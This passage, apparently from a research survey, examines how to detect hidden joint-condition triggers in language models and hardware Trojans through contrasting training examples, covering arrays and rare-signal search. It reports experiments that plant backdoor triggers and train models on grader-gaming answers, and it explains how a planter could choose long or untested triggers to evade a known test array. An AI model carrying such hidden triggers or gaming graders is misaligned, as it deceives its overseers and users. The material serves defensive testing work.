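Contrasting examples can even determine whether the behavior appears often or rarely. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer requests from "Michael" with bird names that have been out of use since the 19th century. Trained on these examples alone, the model adopted a 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael's general questions. When they added requests from other people, answered with modern bird names, the rate rose to 71.9% for Michael and stayed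 low for everyone else.

Their explanation is a small regression model. Every example of the behavior contains both the task (naming a bird) and the trigger (the name Michael), so training could tie the behavior to either. Training favors small changes to the model, and tying the behavior to the task takes a smaller change, because the task makes up much more of the input than one name does. The behavior then fails to appear when Michael asks about something else. Contrasting examples show the same task without the behavior, which leaves the name as the better explanation. The formula for the share of the behavior that carries over to other prompts with the trigger is

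L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Here n_p is the number of examples with the behavior, n_c is the number of contrasting examples, and q is how closely the two kinds match, from 0 to 1. The constants a (for the task alone) and c (for the trigger alone) express the model's resistance to change as a number of imaginary examples without the behavior. Clarke and colleagues set a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 examples of the behavior and no contrasting examples, L is about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched contrasting examples raises L to 76%, but adding 95,000 more examples of the behavior leaves it at 3%.

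An experiment with the same numbers had much the same result. The examples were lists of numbers that a copy of Qwen3-8B had written for Michael while instructed to answer in German. A model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered Michael in German. With 100,000 contrasting lists, it did so 72% of the time, and with 100,000 of Michael's lists and no contrasting ones, it did so at most 4% of the time. But the formula doesn't fit every case, since a small Gemma model learned the German behavior from a large enough set of Michael's lists without any contrast, reaching 74% in one run.

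Contrasting examples work best when they closely resemble the examples of the behavior. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on answers that gamed a grading scheme, under a system prompt that told it only to pass the grading script. With closely matched contrasting examples, 15.7% of its answers to unrelated questions under that prompt were misaligned. The rate was 9.7% when general instructions replaced the matched examples, 6.0% with mathematics problems, and 6.7% with no contrasting examples. The model still did not learn the condition exactly. It gave misaligned answers 9.5% of the time under a similar system prompt that it had never seen and that did not mention gaming the grader, compared with 5.0% for the untrained model.

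These experiments contrast one trigger with its absence. To learn a strict joint condition, a model also needs examples where only part of the trigger is present and the behavior does not occur. A trigger of order k has 2^k − 2 such partial triggers, which is two at order 2, 14 at order 4 and 1,022 at order 10. Ordinary training data is unlikely to cover them all evenly. Tülu 3's training data, for example, included many mathematics questions without LaTeX, but probably much less LaTeX outside mathematics. It therefore gave good evidence that LaTeX mattered for using sympy and weaker evidence that the subject did. For this reason, accidental triggers of high order should often be looser than planted ones, and so easier to find, though this is an inference from how contrast works, not a measured result.

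### Model, training and order

Model size does not predict in any simple way how exactly a model learns a joint condition. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear pattern by size or fine-tuning method in how models responded to fragments of the trigger. In the 2023 experiments, larger models generally needed more examples before the joint condition became stable, and progress was erratic. As the number of examples rose, LLaMA-30B's activation rate on the full trigger fell from 97% to 50%, then rose to 100%.

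How selectively a model responds to a trigger also depends on the stage of training. One test model in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* replies with a Voldemort quotation when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Early in training, it also did this on a significant share of prompts without the trigger, and it became selective only later. Wen and colleagues made a model more selective by training it to ignore inputs just short of its length condition. Activation near the boundary fell, but so did the peak rate on inputs that met the condition. Someone who plants a trigger may therefore have to choose between a behavior that is hard to set off by accident and one that works every time.

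Much less is known about how the number of conditions affects learning. The closest comparison comes from the shopping agents, whose first, second and third planted actions require one, two and three triggers. When all the required triggers were present, Llama-3.1-8B's success rate fell slightly, from 99% to 98% to 95%, while Qwen3-8B's went from 100% to 95% and back to 100%. There is no clear trend, and the actions also come at different points in the task, so they differ in more than the number of triggers. None of these experiments used more than three separate conditions or a model larger than 30 billion parameters, and all of them planted the condition on purpose.

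The samples are also too small to show that a leak is zero. Qiu and colleagues tested each partial chain on 393 runs. A leak of 0.25% would produce no hits in 393 runs about 37% of the time, yet it would be enough to halve the search for a four-condition trigger with 100 values per factor.

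## Covering arrays and pairwise testing

Random tests will probably include any given combination of conditions, but a tester can also choose a set of tests that is certain to include it. A *covering array* of strength t is a test set in which every combination of values of every t factors occurs at least once. When t is 2, this is *pairwise testing*. The smallest useful example has three yes/no factors and takes four tests instead of eight:

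| Test | In French | Mentions fruit | Search tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |

Any two columns contain all four pairs of answers, so these four prompts will set off any trigger made up of two of these conditions. No prompt has "yes" in all three columns, so a model that misbehaves only when a French prompt mentions fruit and the search tool is available would behave normally in all four tests.

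### What the guarantee costs

A fixed list of tests will set off every possible trigger of order t only if it includes every combination of t conditions, because any omitted combination could be a trigger. The list must therefore be a covering array of strength t, and the size of the smallest such array is the minimum number of tests needed. If each factor has v values, that number is at least v^t, because any t factors have v^t different settings and each test can include only one of them. For the earlier device with 20 factors of ten values each, covering every combination of four conditions takes at least 10,000 tests.

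An upper limit comes from a short argument about random tests, which Sarkar and Colbourn (2016), in *Upper bounds on the size of covering arrays*, set out before improving on it. Fill N tests with random values. One test lacks a particular combination of t conditions with probability 1 − 1/v^t, and all N tests lack it with probability (1 − 1/v^t)^N. There are C(n,t)·v^t combinations, so the expected number missing from the whole set is

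C(n,t)·v^t·(1 − 1/v^t)^N.

Every test set misses a whole number of combinations, so if the average over all possible sets is below 1, at least one set misses none. That set is a covering array. The average falls to 1 at about N = v^t·ln(C(n,t)·v^t). For the 20-factor device, ln(48,450,000) is about 17.7, which gives 177,000 tests.

This shows that a covering array of that size exists, but a particular random set of 177,000 tests has only about a 37% chance of being a covering array. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 207,000 tests. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports a random test set for this case that reached full coverage with 157,390 tests.

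The number of tests grows slowly as factors are added. With 1,000 factors instead of 20, the formula gives 337,000 tests, less than twice as many. Raising the strength from 4 to 5 with the original 20 factors gives 2.1 million, about twelve times as many. *Asymptotic size of covering arrays* (Francetić and Stevens, 2015) explains that the size of the smallest array grows in proportion to the logarithm of n when t and v stay fixed. Some growth is unavoidable. Two factors with identical columns would never take different values in the same test, so every column has to be different, and N tests allow only v^N different columns.

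Mathematicians know the exact minimum for only one family of arrays, those that cover all pairs of yes/no factors. For n factors, the minimum number of tests is the smallest N for which n ≤ C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉), where ⌈N/2⌉ means N/2 rounded up. Four tests are enough for three factors, as in the table above, and ten for 126 factors.

For larger problems, a tester can do much better than drawing random tests until nothing is missing, because the last few combinations take most of the time. Sarkar and Colbourn's improvement is to stop early and write one test for each remaining gap. On the 20-factor device, about 85,000 random tests leave 10,000 combinations missing on average, so the total is about 95,000. Specialized software does better still:

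| Way of covering all four-way combinations (20 factors, ten values each) | Tests |
|---|---|
| Theoretical minimum, v^t | 10,000 |
| Rough estimate from 2004 | 20,000 |
| Array built by NIST's ACTS software | 48,374 |
| Random tests, then one for each gap | about 95,000 |
| Random tests alone | about 177,000 |

The estimate of 20,000 comes from a 2004 paper by Kuhn and colleagues, who assumed that real arrays would be at most two or three times the theoretical minimum. The ACTS array in the 2010 handbook is nearly five times the minimum. ACTS doesn't find the smallest possible array even in easy cases. It uses ten tests to cover all pairs of ten yes/no factors, while the exact formula gives a minimum of six.

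The guarantee helps less than these figures suggest when a tester is looking for a single trigger. 48,374 random tests cover about 99.2% of the four-way combinations, so an array of the same size raises the chance of testing any one of them by less than one percentage point. The difference is larger for pairs. One software tool covers all pairs on the 20-factor device with 180 tests, while 180 random tests would have only an 84% chance of hitting a given pair. The difference also grows when there are many triggers to find. With 100 independent four-way triggers, the 48,374 random tests have about a 45% chance of hitting them all, while the array is certain to do so.

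### Building an array one factor at a time

In *IPOG*, Lei, Kacker and colleagues describe a construction that starts with the first t factors and adds the others one by one. Their worked example, at strength 3, has three factors with the values 0 and 1 and a fourth with the values 0, 1 and 2.

The algorithm first lists all eight settings of the first three factors, from 000 to 111. It then adds the fourth factor, which has three values. Each value must occur with every setting of every pair of earlier factors, which makes 36 combinations to cover (three pairs, with 2 × 2 × 3 combinations each).

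In the step called *horizontal growth*, the algorithm adds a value for the fourth factor to each existing test, choosing the value that covers the most missing combinations. When it reaches 011, for instance, it adds 0, which covers three new combinations. Adding 1 would cover only two, because an earlier test, 0011, already combines a 0 in first place with a 1 in third and fourth. After this step, the eight tests cover 24 of the 36 combinations.

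*Vertical growth* then adds new tests for the other 12 combinations. One missing combination has 1 in first place, 0 in second and 0 in fourth. No existing test can include it, so the algorithm adds the test 10–0 and leaves the third value open. Another missing combination has 0 in second place, 1 in third and 0 in fourth. It fits the open test, which becomes 1010. Six new tests cover all 12 combinations, and the finished array has 14 tests out of 24 possible inputs. The algorithm would repeat both steps for a fifth factor.

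Choosing the best value at each step doesn't always lead to the smallest array. The minimum here is 12 tests, which can be built from the four-test array at the start of this section. The first value of the fourth factor gets those four tests, the second gets the same tests with every 0 and 1 swapped, and the third gets either set.

The main practical limit is keeping track of which combinations are still uncovered. When IPOG adds the last factor of the 20-factor device at strength 4, it has to track 9.69 million combinations. Sarkar and Colbourn's example, six-way coverage for 54 factors with three values each, involves 18.8 billion. Their two-stage method avoids most of this storage because its random stage only needs to count the uncovered combinations.

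Constraints between factors make the problem harder. Medeiros, Kästner and colleagues (2016), in *A Comparison of 10 Sampling Algorithms for Configurable Systems*, tried to build arrays for the Linux kernel, whose settings must satisfy 293,826 constraint clauses. They could not produce a three-way array even with 120 gigabytes of memory. A developer of one of the tools estimated that the job might take months and need 1.6 terabytes. They produced a pairwise array, but it missed some valid pairs because the software used shortcuts that do not guarantee full coverage.

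### How many conditions real faults need

A covering array is most useful when few faults have an order above its strength. Kuhn and colleagues (2004) examined which orders occur in practice by analyzing 329 error reports from the development of a NASA system for managing scientific data and comparing them with earlier studies. One of those studies covered 15 years of medical-device recalls. Of the 342 recalls that involved software, only 109 had enough detail to show how many conditions the failure needed. One or two conditions were enough in 97% of these, and the other three failures needed at most four.

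The 2010 handbook puts these figures beside those for other software. The table shows the cumulative percentage of failures that needed no more than the given number of conditions:

| Software | 1 condition | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% | | |
| NASA system | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% | | |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
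| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| Network security | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% | 100% | |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (errors inserted on purpose) | not reported | 53% | 74% | 89% | 100% | |

No failure needed more than six conditions, and six may be an overestimate. Some browser and server reports did not make clear whether every listed condition was necessary, and the researchers counted the doubtful ones. The handbook also gives figures for 3,045 denial-of-service vulnerabilities, which let an attacker make a system unavailable. One condition was enough for 93% of them, and none needed more than three.

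NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* uses the term *interaction rule* for the pattern in which one or two factors cause most failures and progressively fewer failures involve three or more. If no failure needs more than t conditions, covering every combination of t conditions finds as many failures as testing every possible input. NIST describes four-way to six-way testing as "effectively exhaustive" but notes that it does not guarantee finding every defect.

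Kuhn and colleagues cautioned in 2004 that the claim holds only if each factor has a small set of discrete values and the software's behavior doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. They also pointed out that nobody can know in advance how many conditions the faults in a new system will need. They suggested looking at the history of similar systems and testing one level higher. If no known failure had needed more than four conditions, the tester would cover all combinations of five.

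When a factor has too many values, testers divide them into classes and assume that the system treats every member of a class alike. For text, they can also divide the input into slots. *Combinatorial Security Testing Course* (Simos, Kuhn and colleagues, 2018) does this for cross-site scripting, an attack that slips code into a web page. It splits the attack text into 11 parts, such as the opening tag, the spacing and the payload, each with three to 23 options. This allows about 349 million attack strings before constraints, but a list that covers every pair of options could have as few as 345, since the two largest parts have 23 and 15 options. In one analysis, all the successful attacks shared the same two parts. The list worked because attack code has a rigid structure. A class like "mentions fruit" is much less safe, since a model might react to mangoes but not to apples.

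Testing the order of events requires a different kind of array. A *sequence covering array* lists events in various orders so that every t of them occur in every possible order, possibly with other events in between. For t = 2, two tests are always enough, one listing the events in any order and the other reversing that list. The handbook gives 14 tests for all three-event orders among ten events, and 72 for all four-event orders. A tester could use such an array against the shopping agents described earlier, whose three triggers had to appear in sequence, but would first have to guess that "tq" belonged on the list of events.

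### What later studies found

Bug databases record only the failures that somebody noticed and described. A fault that needs eight conditions might cause one unexplained crash in a decade and never appear in the statistics. Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff, in *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved in Failures*, found that hard-to-reproduce bugs tend to involve more factors, which is a sign of this bias.

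Testing every possible configuration removes this problem. Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues did this in *Test them all, is it worth it?* (2017) for JHipster, a program that generates web applications from a list of options. Testing all 26,256 valid configurations took 4,376 hours of computing time, and more than a third failed. Six faults accounted for 99.1% of the failures. Five of them occurred only with a particular combination of two options and one with a combination of four, which fits the rule well. The 12 configurations that JHipster's developers tested regularly had revealed none of the six.

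The rule's upper limit of six factors is less certain. NIST's *Combinatorial testing*, last updated in June 2025, states that nobody has found a failure involving more than six factors since the original studies. But the 135 known faults that Medeiros and colleagues collected from 24 open-source programs include one that appears only when seven options are all switched off. The rest of their data supports the general pattern, since 113 of the faults need only one or two options.

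The five-way arrays in their study caught the seven-option fault anyway. An array of strength t contains many larger combinations by chance, especially when each factor has only two values. A given combination of seven yes/no settings occurs in about one random test out of 128, so a few hundred tests will usually include it. With ten values per factor, a given combination of seven settings would occur in about one test out of ten million.

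### What pairwise testing misses

On the 20-factor device, the 180 pairwise tests cover every pair of conditions but only a small share of the larger combinations. Each test contains 4,845 sets of four conditions, so together they cover at most 872,100 of the 48,450,000 possible sets, or 1.8%. For sets of three, the limit is 18%. A tester who reports "100% pairwise coverage" may therefore have missed at least 98% of the possible four-condition triggers.

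Coverage is much higher when factors have few values. In one example in the handbook, a pairwise array happened to cover 76% of three-way combinations, 43% of four-way and 22% of five-way. The same number of random tests covered 74%, 50% and 31%. For combinations larger than those it was designed to cover, an array may therefore do no better than random testing, and it can do worse. The handbook suggests this may be because a compact array, which wastes few tests on repeats, has fewer tests and so includes fewer of the larger combinations.

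JHipster shows both sides of this trade-off. A pairwise array of 41 configurations found all five faults triggered by two options but missed the one triggered by four. That four-option fault was present in 5.6% of all configurations, so a random sample of 41 would have had about a 90% chance of catching it. But the rarest two-option fault was present in only 0.5% of configurations, so a random sample of 41 had about an 18% chance of including it, while the array was certain to. Random samples of 41 found 4.5 of the six faults on average, compared with the array's five. A three-way array of 126 configurations found all six, though it caught the four-option fault by luck.

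The guarantee at any strength also assumes that a trigger works every time. A covering array guarantees only one occurrence of each combination, and at the 8.7% activation rate of the fishing-trip prompts, one occurrence will usually produce a normal response. A 95% chance of seeing the behavior requires 33 occurrences. Guaranteeing that many would mean running the 48,374-test array 33 times, or about 1.6 million tests. As calculated earlier, 345,000 random tests give the same chance of detecting any particular trigger of order 4. For unreliable triggers, running new random tests is more efficient than repeating the array.

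### Measuring the coverage of an existing test set

A tester who already has a collection of prompts can measure which combinations it covers and add only the missing ones. The tester first labels each prompt with its value on every factor. A program then goes through each set of t factors and counts how many of the v^t possible settings appear, where v is the number of values each factor can take. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021) illustrates this with four yes/no factors, a to d, and four tests: 0000, 0110, 1001 and 0111.

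| Pair of factors | Coverage | Settings that never occur |
|---|---|---|
| b and d | 100% | none |
| c and d | 100% | none |
| a and b | 75% | 11 |
| a and c | 75% | 11 |
| a and d | 75% | 10 |
| b and c | 50% | 01 and 10 |

The set covers 19 of the 24 possible pairs of conditions, or 79%. But only two of the six pairs of factors are fully covered, so coverage by this stricter measure is 33%. Anyone reporting "pairwise coverage" should therefore specify what they counted. The lowest figure in the table is for b and c, which always have the same value in these tests. Adding more tests in which they match would never reveal a behavior that requires them to differ. Adding the tests 1100 and 1010 covers all five missing pairs of conditions.

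The same count applies to red-teaming results. CrowdStrike's system prompts, for example, covered 54% of the possible pairings of client and place. The measure also shows how much ordinary testing has already covered. The handbook describes a test set that was not designed as a covering array but fully covered about 95% of the pairs of inputs in a system with 94 inputs, most of them yes/no.

These percentages describe only the factors on the tester's list. A test set with complete four-way coverage of language, subject, date and tools may contain no prompt longer than a paragraph, and the percentages won't reflect that gap if length isn't a listed factor. Errors can also come from how text is labeled. If a program labels a prompt "in French" because it contains one French word, the combination counts as covered even though the model may not have reacted to the language.

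### When someone chooses the order

The interaction rule describes faults that programmers introduce by accident. Kacker and Kuhn's *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing* reproduces the pattern with a model based on how many variables a program's decisions usually depend on and what share of combinations testers have already seen. Programmers rarely write conditions that involve many variables. Of the 7,685 decision points the handbook counts in aircraft software, 74% depend on one variable, 94% on at most two, and the most complicated on 19. Testing and everyday use then expose many of the faults that do occur, and developers fix them.

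Neither mechanism limits someone who plants a trigger. That person can choose eight conditions as easily as two, and wants testing to miss the behavior. For the 20-factor device, guaranteeing coverage of every eight-way combination takes at least 100 million tests. The planter only has to write the extra conditions into the training data, though a reliable trigger may also need examples of its 254 partial triggers. Experiments with deliberate triggers in language models have rarely used more than three conditions, so we don't know how many a planter could use before the behavior became unreliable or began to appear without the full trigger.

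A planter who knows the tester's array can also choose a trigger that it misses. The 48,374-test array covers at most 48% of the possible five-way combinations, so if the tester uses a published array, or runs the same one on every model, the planter can pick a combination from the rest. The tester can prevent this by drawing random tests after receiving the model. Each five-way trigger then has about a 38% chance of appearing among 48,374 tests, whatever the planter knew beforehand. Randomly relabeling the values of each factor before each use gives a covering array some of the same protection, since it preserves the array's coverage but changes which larger combinations it contains. Engineers who look for malicious circuits in computer chips also have to plan for an opponent who chooses the trigger.

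The rule is a better guide to accidental behaviors in language models, but the comparison with software is loose. A model's behavior comes from patterns in its training data rather than from decision points that a programmer wrote, so the main explanation for the rule does not carry over directly. Ordinary training data has a shortage of contrasting examples, which is a separate reason to expect triggers that combine only a few conditions. Most of the accidental cases described so far fit this expectation, such as LaTeX combined with mathematics, or a permissive note combined with a high-stakes task. But researchers found those cases by looking for simple patterns, and the bug databases have the same bias. A tester can reasonably begin with pairs and move on to sets of three, but has no record of failures comparable to software's to show whether sets of four or six are enough.

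## Planted joint triggers in computer chips

A *hardware Trojan* is a small malicious circuit added to a chip during design or manufacture. Its trigger monitors certain signals in the chip. When those signals all take particular values at once, the trigger activates the *payload*, which does the damage, such as leaking a secret or corrupting the output. Otherwise the chip works normally. Every digital signal is either 0 or 1, so a few AND gates can check for an exact combination of values, without the partial responses that many language models show when only some conditions are met.

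Well-documented hardware Trojan attacks are hard to find. *Locating Hardware Trojans Using Combinatorial Testing for Cryptographic Circuits* (Kampel, Kitsos and Simos, 2022) reports only rumors, such as one about a Syrian radar that failed to warn of an air strike in 2007. Researchers therefore plant their own Trojans. They know each trigger exactly, so they can measure how often a search finds it.

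Voyiatzis, Stefanidis and Kitsos, in *Efficient Triggering of Trojan Hardware Logic*, planted Trojans in a circuit for AES, a widely used encryption algorithm. One Trojan monitors eight of the key's 128 bits. If those bits are 11100101, a single extra gate switches the circuit from encrypting to decrypting, or the reverse, and the output becomes gibberish. This is a trigger of order 8 with two values per factor. There are C(128,8)·2^8, or about 366 trillion, possible triggers of this kind, and a random key matches any given one with probability 1 in 256.

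### Covering every short trigger

A black-box tester can run the chip and a trusted software version of AES on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Any difference reveals a Trojan. Simos (2015), in *Combinatorial Security Testing*, reports experiments, run with Kitsos and two other colleagues, that took the inputs from covering arrays. The team compared the size of these arrays with that of an older construction, which Lesperance, Kulkarni and Cheng had applied to Trojans in a 2015 ASP-DAC conference paper.

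*Verification Techniques for Hardware Security* (Fern, 2016) explains the older construction in full. (Lesperance is Fern's maiden name.) The construction uses every input with certain numbers of ones. To cover all pairs of bits, it uses the 128 inputs with a single 1 and the input that is all ones. Any two bits take the values 10, 01 and 00 in the first 128 tests, and 11 in the last. For triggers of k bits out of n, the construction needs C(n, ⌊k/2⌋) + C(n, k − ⌊k/2⌋ − 1) tests, where ⌊k/2⌋ means k/2 rounded down. The table shows both sizes, and how often each covering array activated three Trojans of different lengths.

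| Strength | Tests, older construction | Tests, covering array | Activations, 2-bit trigger | Activations, 4-bit trigger | Activations, 8-bit trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 129 | 11 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 256 | 37 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 8,256 | 112 | 32 | 7 | 1 |
| 5 | 16,256 | 252 | 62 | 14 | 1 |
| 6 | 349,504 | 720 | 307 | 73 | 6 |
| 7 | 682,752 | 2,462 | 615 | 153 | 10 |
| 8 | 11,009,376 | 17,544 | 4,246 | 1,294 | 178 |

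The 178 activations in the last row overstate how well the array works. That Trojan's trigger was eight ones, a pattern the array contains unusually often. When Voyiatzis and colleagues kept the same number of monitored bits but changed the pattern, most Trojans activated between 43 and 66 times, fewer than the 69 or so expected by chance.

Voyiatzis and colleagues also compared the arrays with random tests. A set of 720 random inputs contained 99.998% of all six-bit combinations but missed 4.3 million, while the array of 720 missed none. They concluded that there was no reason to use random tests, although they could not count the missing combinations beyond six bits. The earlier formula for random coverage shows that their conclusion fails at eight bits. About 8,600 random tests reduce the expected number of untested combinations to one, which makes the array of 17,544 tests about twice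 as large as it needs to be. With 17,544 random tests, the chance that any combination remains untested is less than one in a quadrillion, so the array's guarantee adds almost nothing.

### Triggers longer than the tester assumed

If a trigger has more bits than an array's chosen strength, the array finds it only by chance, so a stronger array can do worse than a weaker one. In one trial by Voyiatzis and colleagues, the 11-test array activated an eight-bit Trojan that the 252-test array missed.

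The older construction does far worse than random testing. Its tests for eight-bit triggers all contain exactly four ones or exactly three zeros, so a 16-bit trigger with a more even mix of ones and zeros never appears in them. Fern calculated that these tests have only a 4.9% chance of activating a random 16-bit trigger, while the same number of random tests would almost certainly succeed. As a compromise, Fern suggests using half the tests for the guarantee and half for random inputs. With about 33,000 tests, this guarantees every trigger of up to five bits and gives a 21% chance of finding a 16-bit one, compared with 39% for random tests alone. But 33,000 random tests would almost certainly include every five-bit combination too, so the compromise gains nothing here.

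An attacker can always monitor more bits. In Fern's AES circuit, an eight-bit trigger took about 32 gates and a trigger on all 128 bits took 232, which increased the circuit's area by 1%. No black-box test would ever find the 128-bit trigger. The argument for concentrating on short triggers is that extra gates take up space and power. In one experiment Fern describes, the layout software could not fit even 16 AND gates into a chip that was 99% full. This constraint limits an attacker at the factory, but it places practically no limit on a supplier who delivers a finished block of circuitry, which the customer cannot easily inspect.

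Some Trojans also require a sequence of patterns. If the same pattern has to occur m times, the tester can repeat the whole test set m times. If m different patterns have to occur one directly after another, Fern's method needs every sequence of m tests. Two-bit patterns take 129 tests, so a sequence of three such patterns takes 129³, or about 2.1 million, test sequences.

### Locating the trigger

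Once a test has revealed a Trojan, the tester may want to know which bits it monitors. Kampel and colleagues developed a method that, under specific assumptions, is guaranteed to locate every trigger up to a chosen length. They demonstrated it on AES for triggers of up to eight bits. The method uses only the list of tests and their results, and the analysis takes negligible time. Simos, Kampel and Kitsos report in *Combinatorial Methods Enable the Detection and Location of Hardware Trojan Horses* that a list of tests fixed in advance works well for this, so the tester does not have to choose each test based on the previous result.

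This is possible because a Trojan of this kind acts every time its trigger is present, so any combination that occurs in a test with normal output cannot be the trigger. With enough tests, the normal results eliminate every candidate except the real trigger. This would fail on an unreliable trigger, such as the fishing-trip prompts.

### Driving rare signals inside the chip

A tester who has the chip's design can simulate it and watch every internal signal. An attacker who doesn't want the Trojan to go off by accident has a reason to build its trigger from signals that rarely take a certain value. *MERO* (Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues, 2009) based a search on the assumption that attackers do this.

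MERO first simulates 100,000 random inputs and lists the signals that take one of their two values in at most 20% of those inputs. It ranks the inputs by how many listed signals are at their rare value. Starting with the highest-ranked input, it flips each bit in turn and keeps the change if more listed signals reach their rare values. It continues until every listed signal has reached its rare value at least N times, where N is typically 1,000.

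MERO doesn't aim for any particular combination. It makes each rare value common enough that combinations should occur along the way. If the signals are independent, the expected number of times that a trigger of q signals occurs is

S = c·N·p₂·p₃·…·p_q,

where p₂ to p_q are the frequencies of the rare values of all the signals but the first, and c is a constant of at least 1 that depends on the test set. Suppose that c is 1, N is 1,000 and each rare value occurs 10% of the time. A trigger of four signals then occurs about once, and a trigger of eight signals about 0.0001 times. MERO reduces the cost of the first condition, but each further condition still multiplies the search by ten.

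Chakraborty and colleagues measured *trigger coverage*, the share of sampled triggers that a test set activates. On eight standard circuits, MERO covered 93.5% of four-signal triggers with about 14,500 tests on average, while 100,000 random tests covered 88.7%. On one circuit MERO covered 80% and the random tests 48%, but on two others the random tests covered more.

An activated Trojan can also go unnoticed, because its effect may never reach the chip's output. Under MERO's tests, only 82.8% of the four-signal Trojans both activated and changed the output.

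### Solving for many signals at once

Lyu and Mishra (2021), in *Scalable Activation of Rare Triggers in Hardware Trojans by Repeated Maximal Clique*, targeted combinations of rare signals directly. Their method, TARMAC, treats each rare signal as a point in a graph and connects two points if some input can give both signals their rare values at the same time. A *clique* is a set of points that are all connected to each other. A trigger is useful to an attacker only if some input can activate it, so its signals must form a clique.

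Even if every pair of signals in a set can take their rare values together, the whole set may not be able to. In Lyu and Mishra's example, signal A takes its rare value only when input 4 is off, signal B only when input 3 is off, and signal D only when exactly one of the two inputs is on. Any two of these signals can take their rare values together, but all three cannot. TARMAC therefore has to check whole sets as well as pairs.

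TARMAC starts with a random signal and adds others one at a time in random order. After each addition, a solver (a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions) checks whether any input activates the whole set. If not, TARMAC drops the new signal. When no more signals fit, the solver produces an input that activates the set, and TARMAC starts again with a different random signal.

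One such input tests every trigger made up of signals in the clique. A clique of 200 signals contains about 55 trillion sets of eight. A trigger is harder to find when the cliques are small, because few of them contain all its signals.

The table compares the methods by trigger size. The rows for two and four signals come from Chakraborty and colleagues. The row for eight comes from Lyu and Mishra, who used a partly different set of circuits and rarer signals.

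| Signals in the trigger | How often each takes its rare value | Random tests | MERO | TARMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | at most 20% | 98.8% | 99.4% | – |
| 4 | at most 20% | 88.7% | 93.5% | – |
| 8 | at most 10% or 0.5%, depending on the circuit | 13.4% | 30.7% | 93.1% |

With the same number of tests, TARMAC found more triggers than MERO. The difference was especially large on a small processor with 906 rare signals, where a typical eight-signal trigger would occur in fewer than one random input in 10^18. A million random tests found none of the 1,000 sampled triggers, while MERO found 0.2% and TARMAC found 95.6%. On a smaller circuit, MERO's coverage fell below 5% when triggers had 16 signals, while TARMAC reached 100% with fewer than 100 tests.

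In principle, this approach can also guarantee that the tests activate every possible trigger, whatever its length. Lyu and Mishra proved that one test for each clique that cannot be extended is enough, and that no smaller test set is. But the number of such cliques can grow as 3^(n/3) for n signals, which is about 10^144 for 906 signals, so TARMAC tests a random sample of them.

Even the full guarantee would cover only triggers built from signals on the list. Voyiatzis and colleagues object that an attacker can make a rare condition out of common ones. For example, thirty independent signals that are each 1 half the time are all 1 at once on about one in a billion inputs, but none of them would look rare. Similarly, Fern points out that AES encryption begins by mixing the message with the secret key, so an attacker who doesn't know the key can reliably control only the message bits, which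 are all equally likely to be 0 or 1. Internal access doesn't show which of these bits to test first, so the work on AES relied on covering every short combination.

TARMAC can activate a trigger even if a few of the trigger's signals are common. Lyu and Mishra also tried it on nine Trojans from a public collection, using tests computed from the clean designs alone, and activated eight. One of the eight had a 14-signal trigger with five signals that were not on the rare list, and the tests set those five to the required values by chance.

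### Larger designs

Both methods have trouble with realistic chips. MERO aims to activate each rare signal 1,000 times, but Lyu and Mishra found that it almost never activated the rarest ones, because flipping single bits of random inputs rarely reaches them. Even on one small circuit where MERO activated every rare signal 1,000 times, it covered only 50.6% of eight-signal triggers.

Jayasena and Mishra report in *Scalable Detection of Hardware Trojans using ATPG-based Activation of Rare Events* that MERO failed on designs with more than about 100,000 signals. TARMAC, which Mishra had co-developed, worked only on parts of an AES circuit of about 91,000 signals, because its logical expressions became too large when it processed the complete circuit.

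Their replacement uses software that chip makers already use to generate tests for manufacturing defects. It keeps the idea of cliques but builds the graph with one query per signal instead of one per pair. On the complete AES circuit, it covered 91% of sampled triggers after about 70 hours. On a processor with nearly 500,000 signals, it covered 55% after more than six days, even though it considered only the 130 rarest signals.

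Jayasena and Mishra also found that controlling a chip's internal state made their tests much faster and more thorough. Many chips have a *scan chain*, extra circuitry that lets a tester load values directly into the chip's memory elements. They used a second method, closer to MERO, to reach the rarely used branches of logic that contained the triggers of ten AES Trojans. Without a scan chain, the method took four to 17 hours for each Trojan and reached between 20% and 100% of these branches. With a scan chain, it reached all of them in at most 11 seconds.

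### Where language models differ

TARMAC depends on working backward from internal signals to an input. A chip's signals are discrete and its design specifies the logic that connects them, so a solver can either find an input or prove that none exists. A language model's activations are continuous numbers with no obvious rare value, and a single number seldom corresponds to a single condition. Language models are also too large for an exact solver. TARMAC failed at 91,000 signals, and even a small language model computes more numbers than that for each token it reads.

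One TARMAC test can also activate 200 rare signals at once, because signals that a chip's trigger doesn't monitor have no effect on it. A prompt that mentioned 200 rare subjects would be incoherent, and the irrelevant ones might suppress the behavior. Chip testers can also compare each output with a correct one, but most prompts have no single correct reply, and a developer whose model learned a condition by accident has no clean copy of the model for comparison.

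The physical argument for short triggers in chips does not apply to language models. Each extra condition in a chip adds gates that an inspector might notice, but a model's weights take up the same space whether its trigger has two conditions or twenty. Any limit on the length of a language model's trigger has to come from how many conditions it can be trained to learn exactly.

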